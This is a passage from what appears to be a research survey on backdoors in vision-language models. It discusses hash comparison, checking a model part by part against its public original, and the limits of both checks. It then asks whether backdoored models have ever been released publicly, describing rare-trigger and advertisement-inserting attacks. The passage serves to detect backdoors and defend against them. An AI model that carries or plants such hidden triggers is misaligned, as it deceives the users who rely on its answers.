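A simpler check that catches many of these cases is to compare the cryptographic hash of a supposed official release with the developer's. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so this would expose even the tiny edits in *TrojanMaxxing*, which could easily go unnoticed in tests on ordinary pictures.

The check also has to cover the code and the list of components, or it would miss Briglia and colleagues' hidden step and EDT's table.

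Comparing a new fine-tuned model's hash with the original's does not reveal tampering, because fine-tuning also changes the hash. Comparing each part with its public original can still narrow the search. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who changes only the projector, because users could check the encoder and language model this way. In LLaVA-1.5, that would leave about 21 million weights to examine instead of more than 7 billion. If the seller says that only the projector was trained but the encoder also differs from the original, the user has good reason to reject the file.

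These checks can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the official release. A model trained on poisoned web data, or altered by a dishonest employee before publication, still has the correct hash and the expected architecture. There may also be no clean original to compare it against, which OrthoPurify needs. GARD and InverTune are more suitable because they need only the suspect encoder and clean pictures.

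### Deliberate backdoors in public use

Researchers planted all the deliberate backdoors in the experiments above, so the results show what is possible but not whether anyone has released a backdoored VLM to deceive real users. The closest evidence is about training data. Carlini and colleagues searched for poisoned domains and found nothing malicious, and the birthday-cake backdoor in CC3M was probably an accident.

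A lack of known cases would be stronger evidence against some attacks than others. If a popular model inserted the same advertisement into thousands of answers, somebody would probably notice and report it. An attacker who used a trigger rarely, against a few chosen victims, would leave much less evidence. A single wrong answer can also look like an ordinary VLM mistake, so the victim may not suspect a backdoor.

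Scanning public models would be more informative than waiting for reports. Suppose a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models finds none among 1,000 models chosen at random from a collection of 100,000. One could then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.33% of the collection is backdoored, which still allows for more than 300 models. This assumes that the detector also catches 90% of the backdoors planted by real attackers, whose methods may differ from the published ones used to test it.
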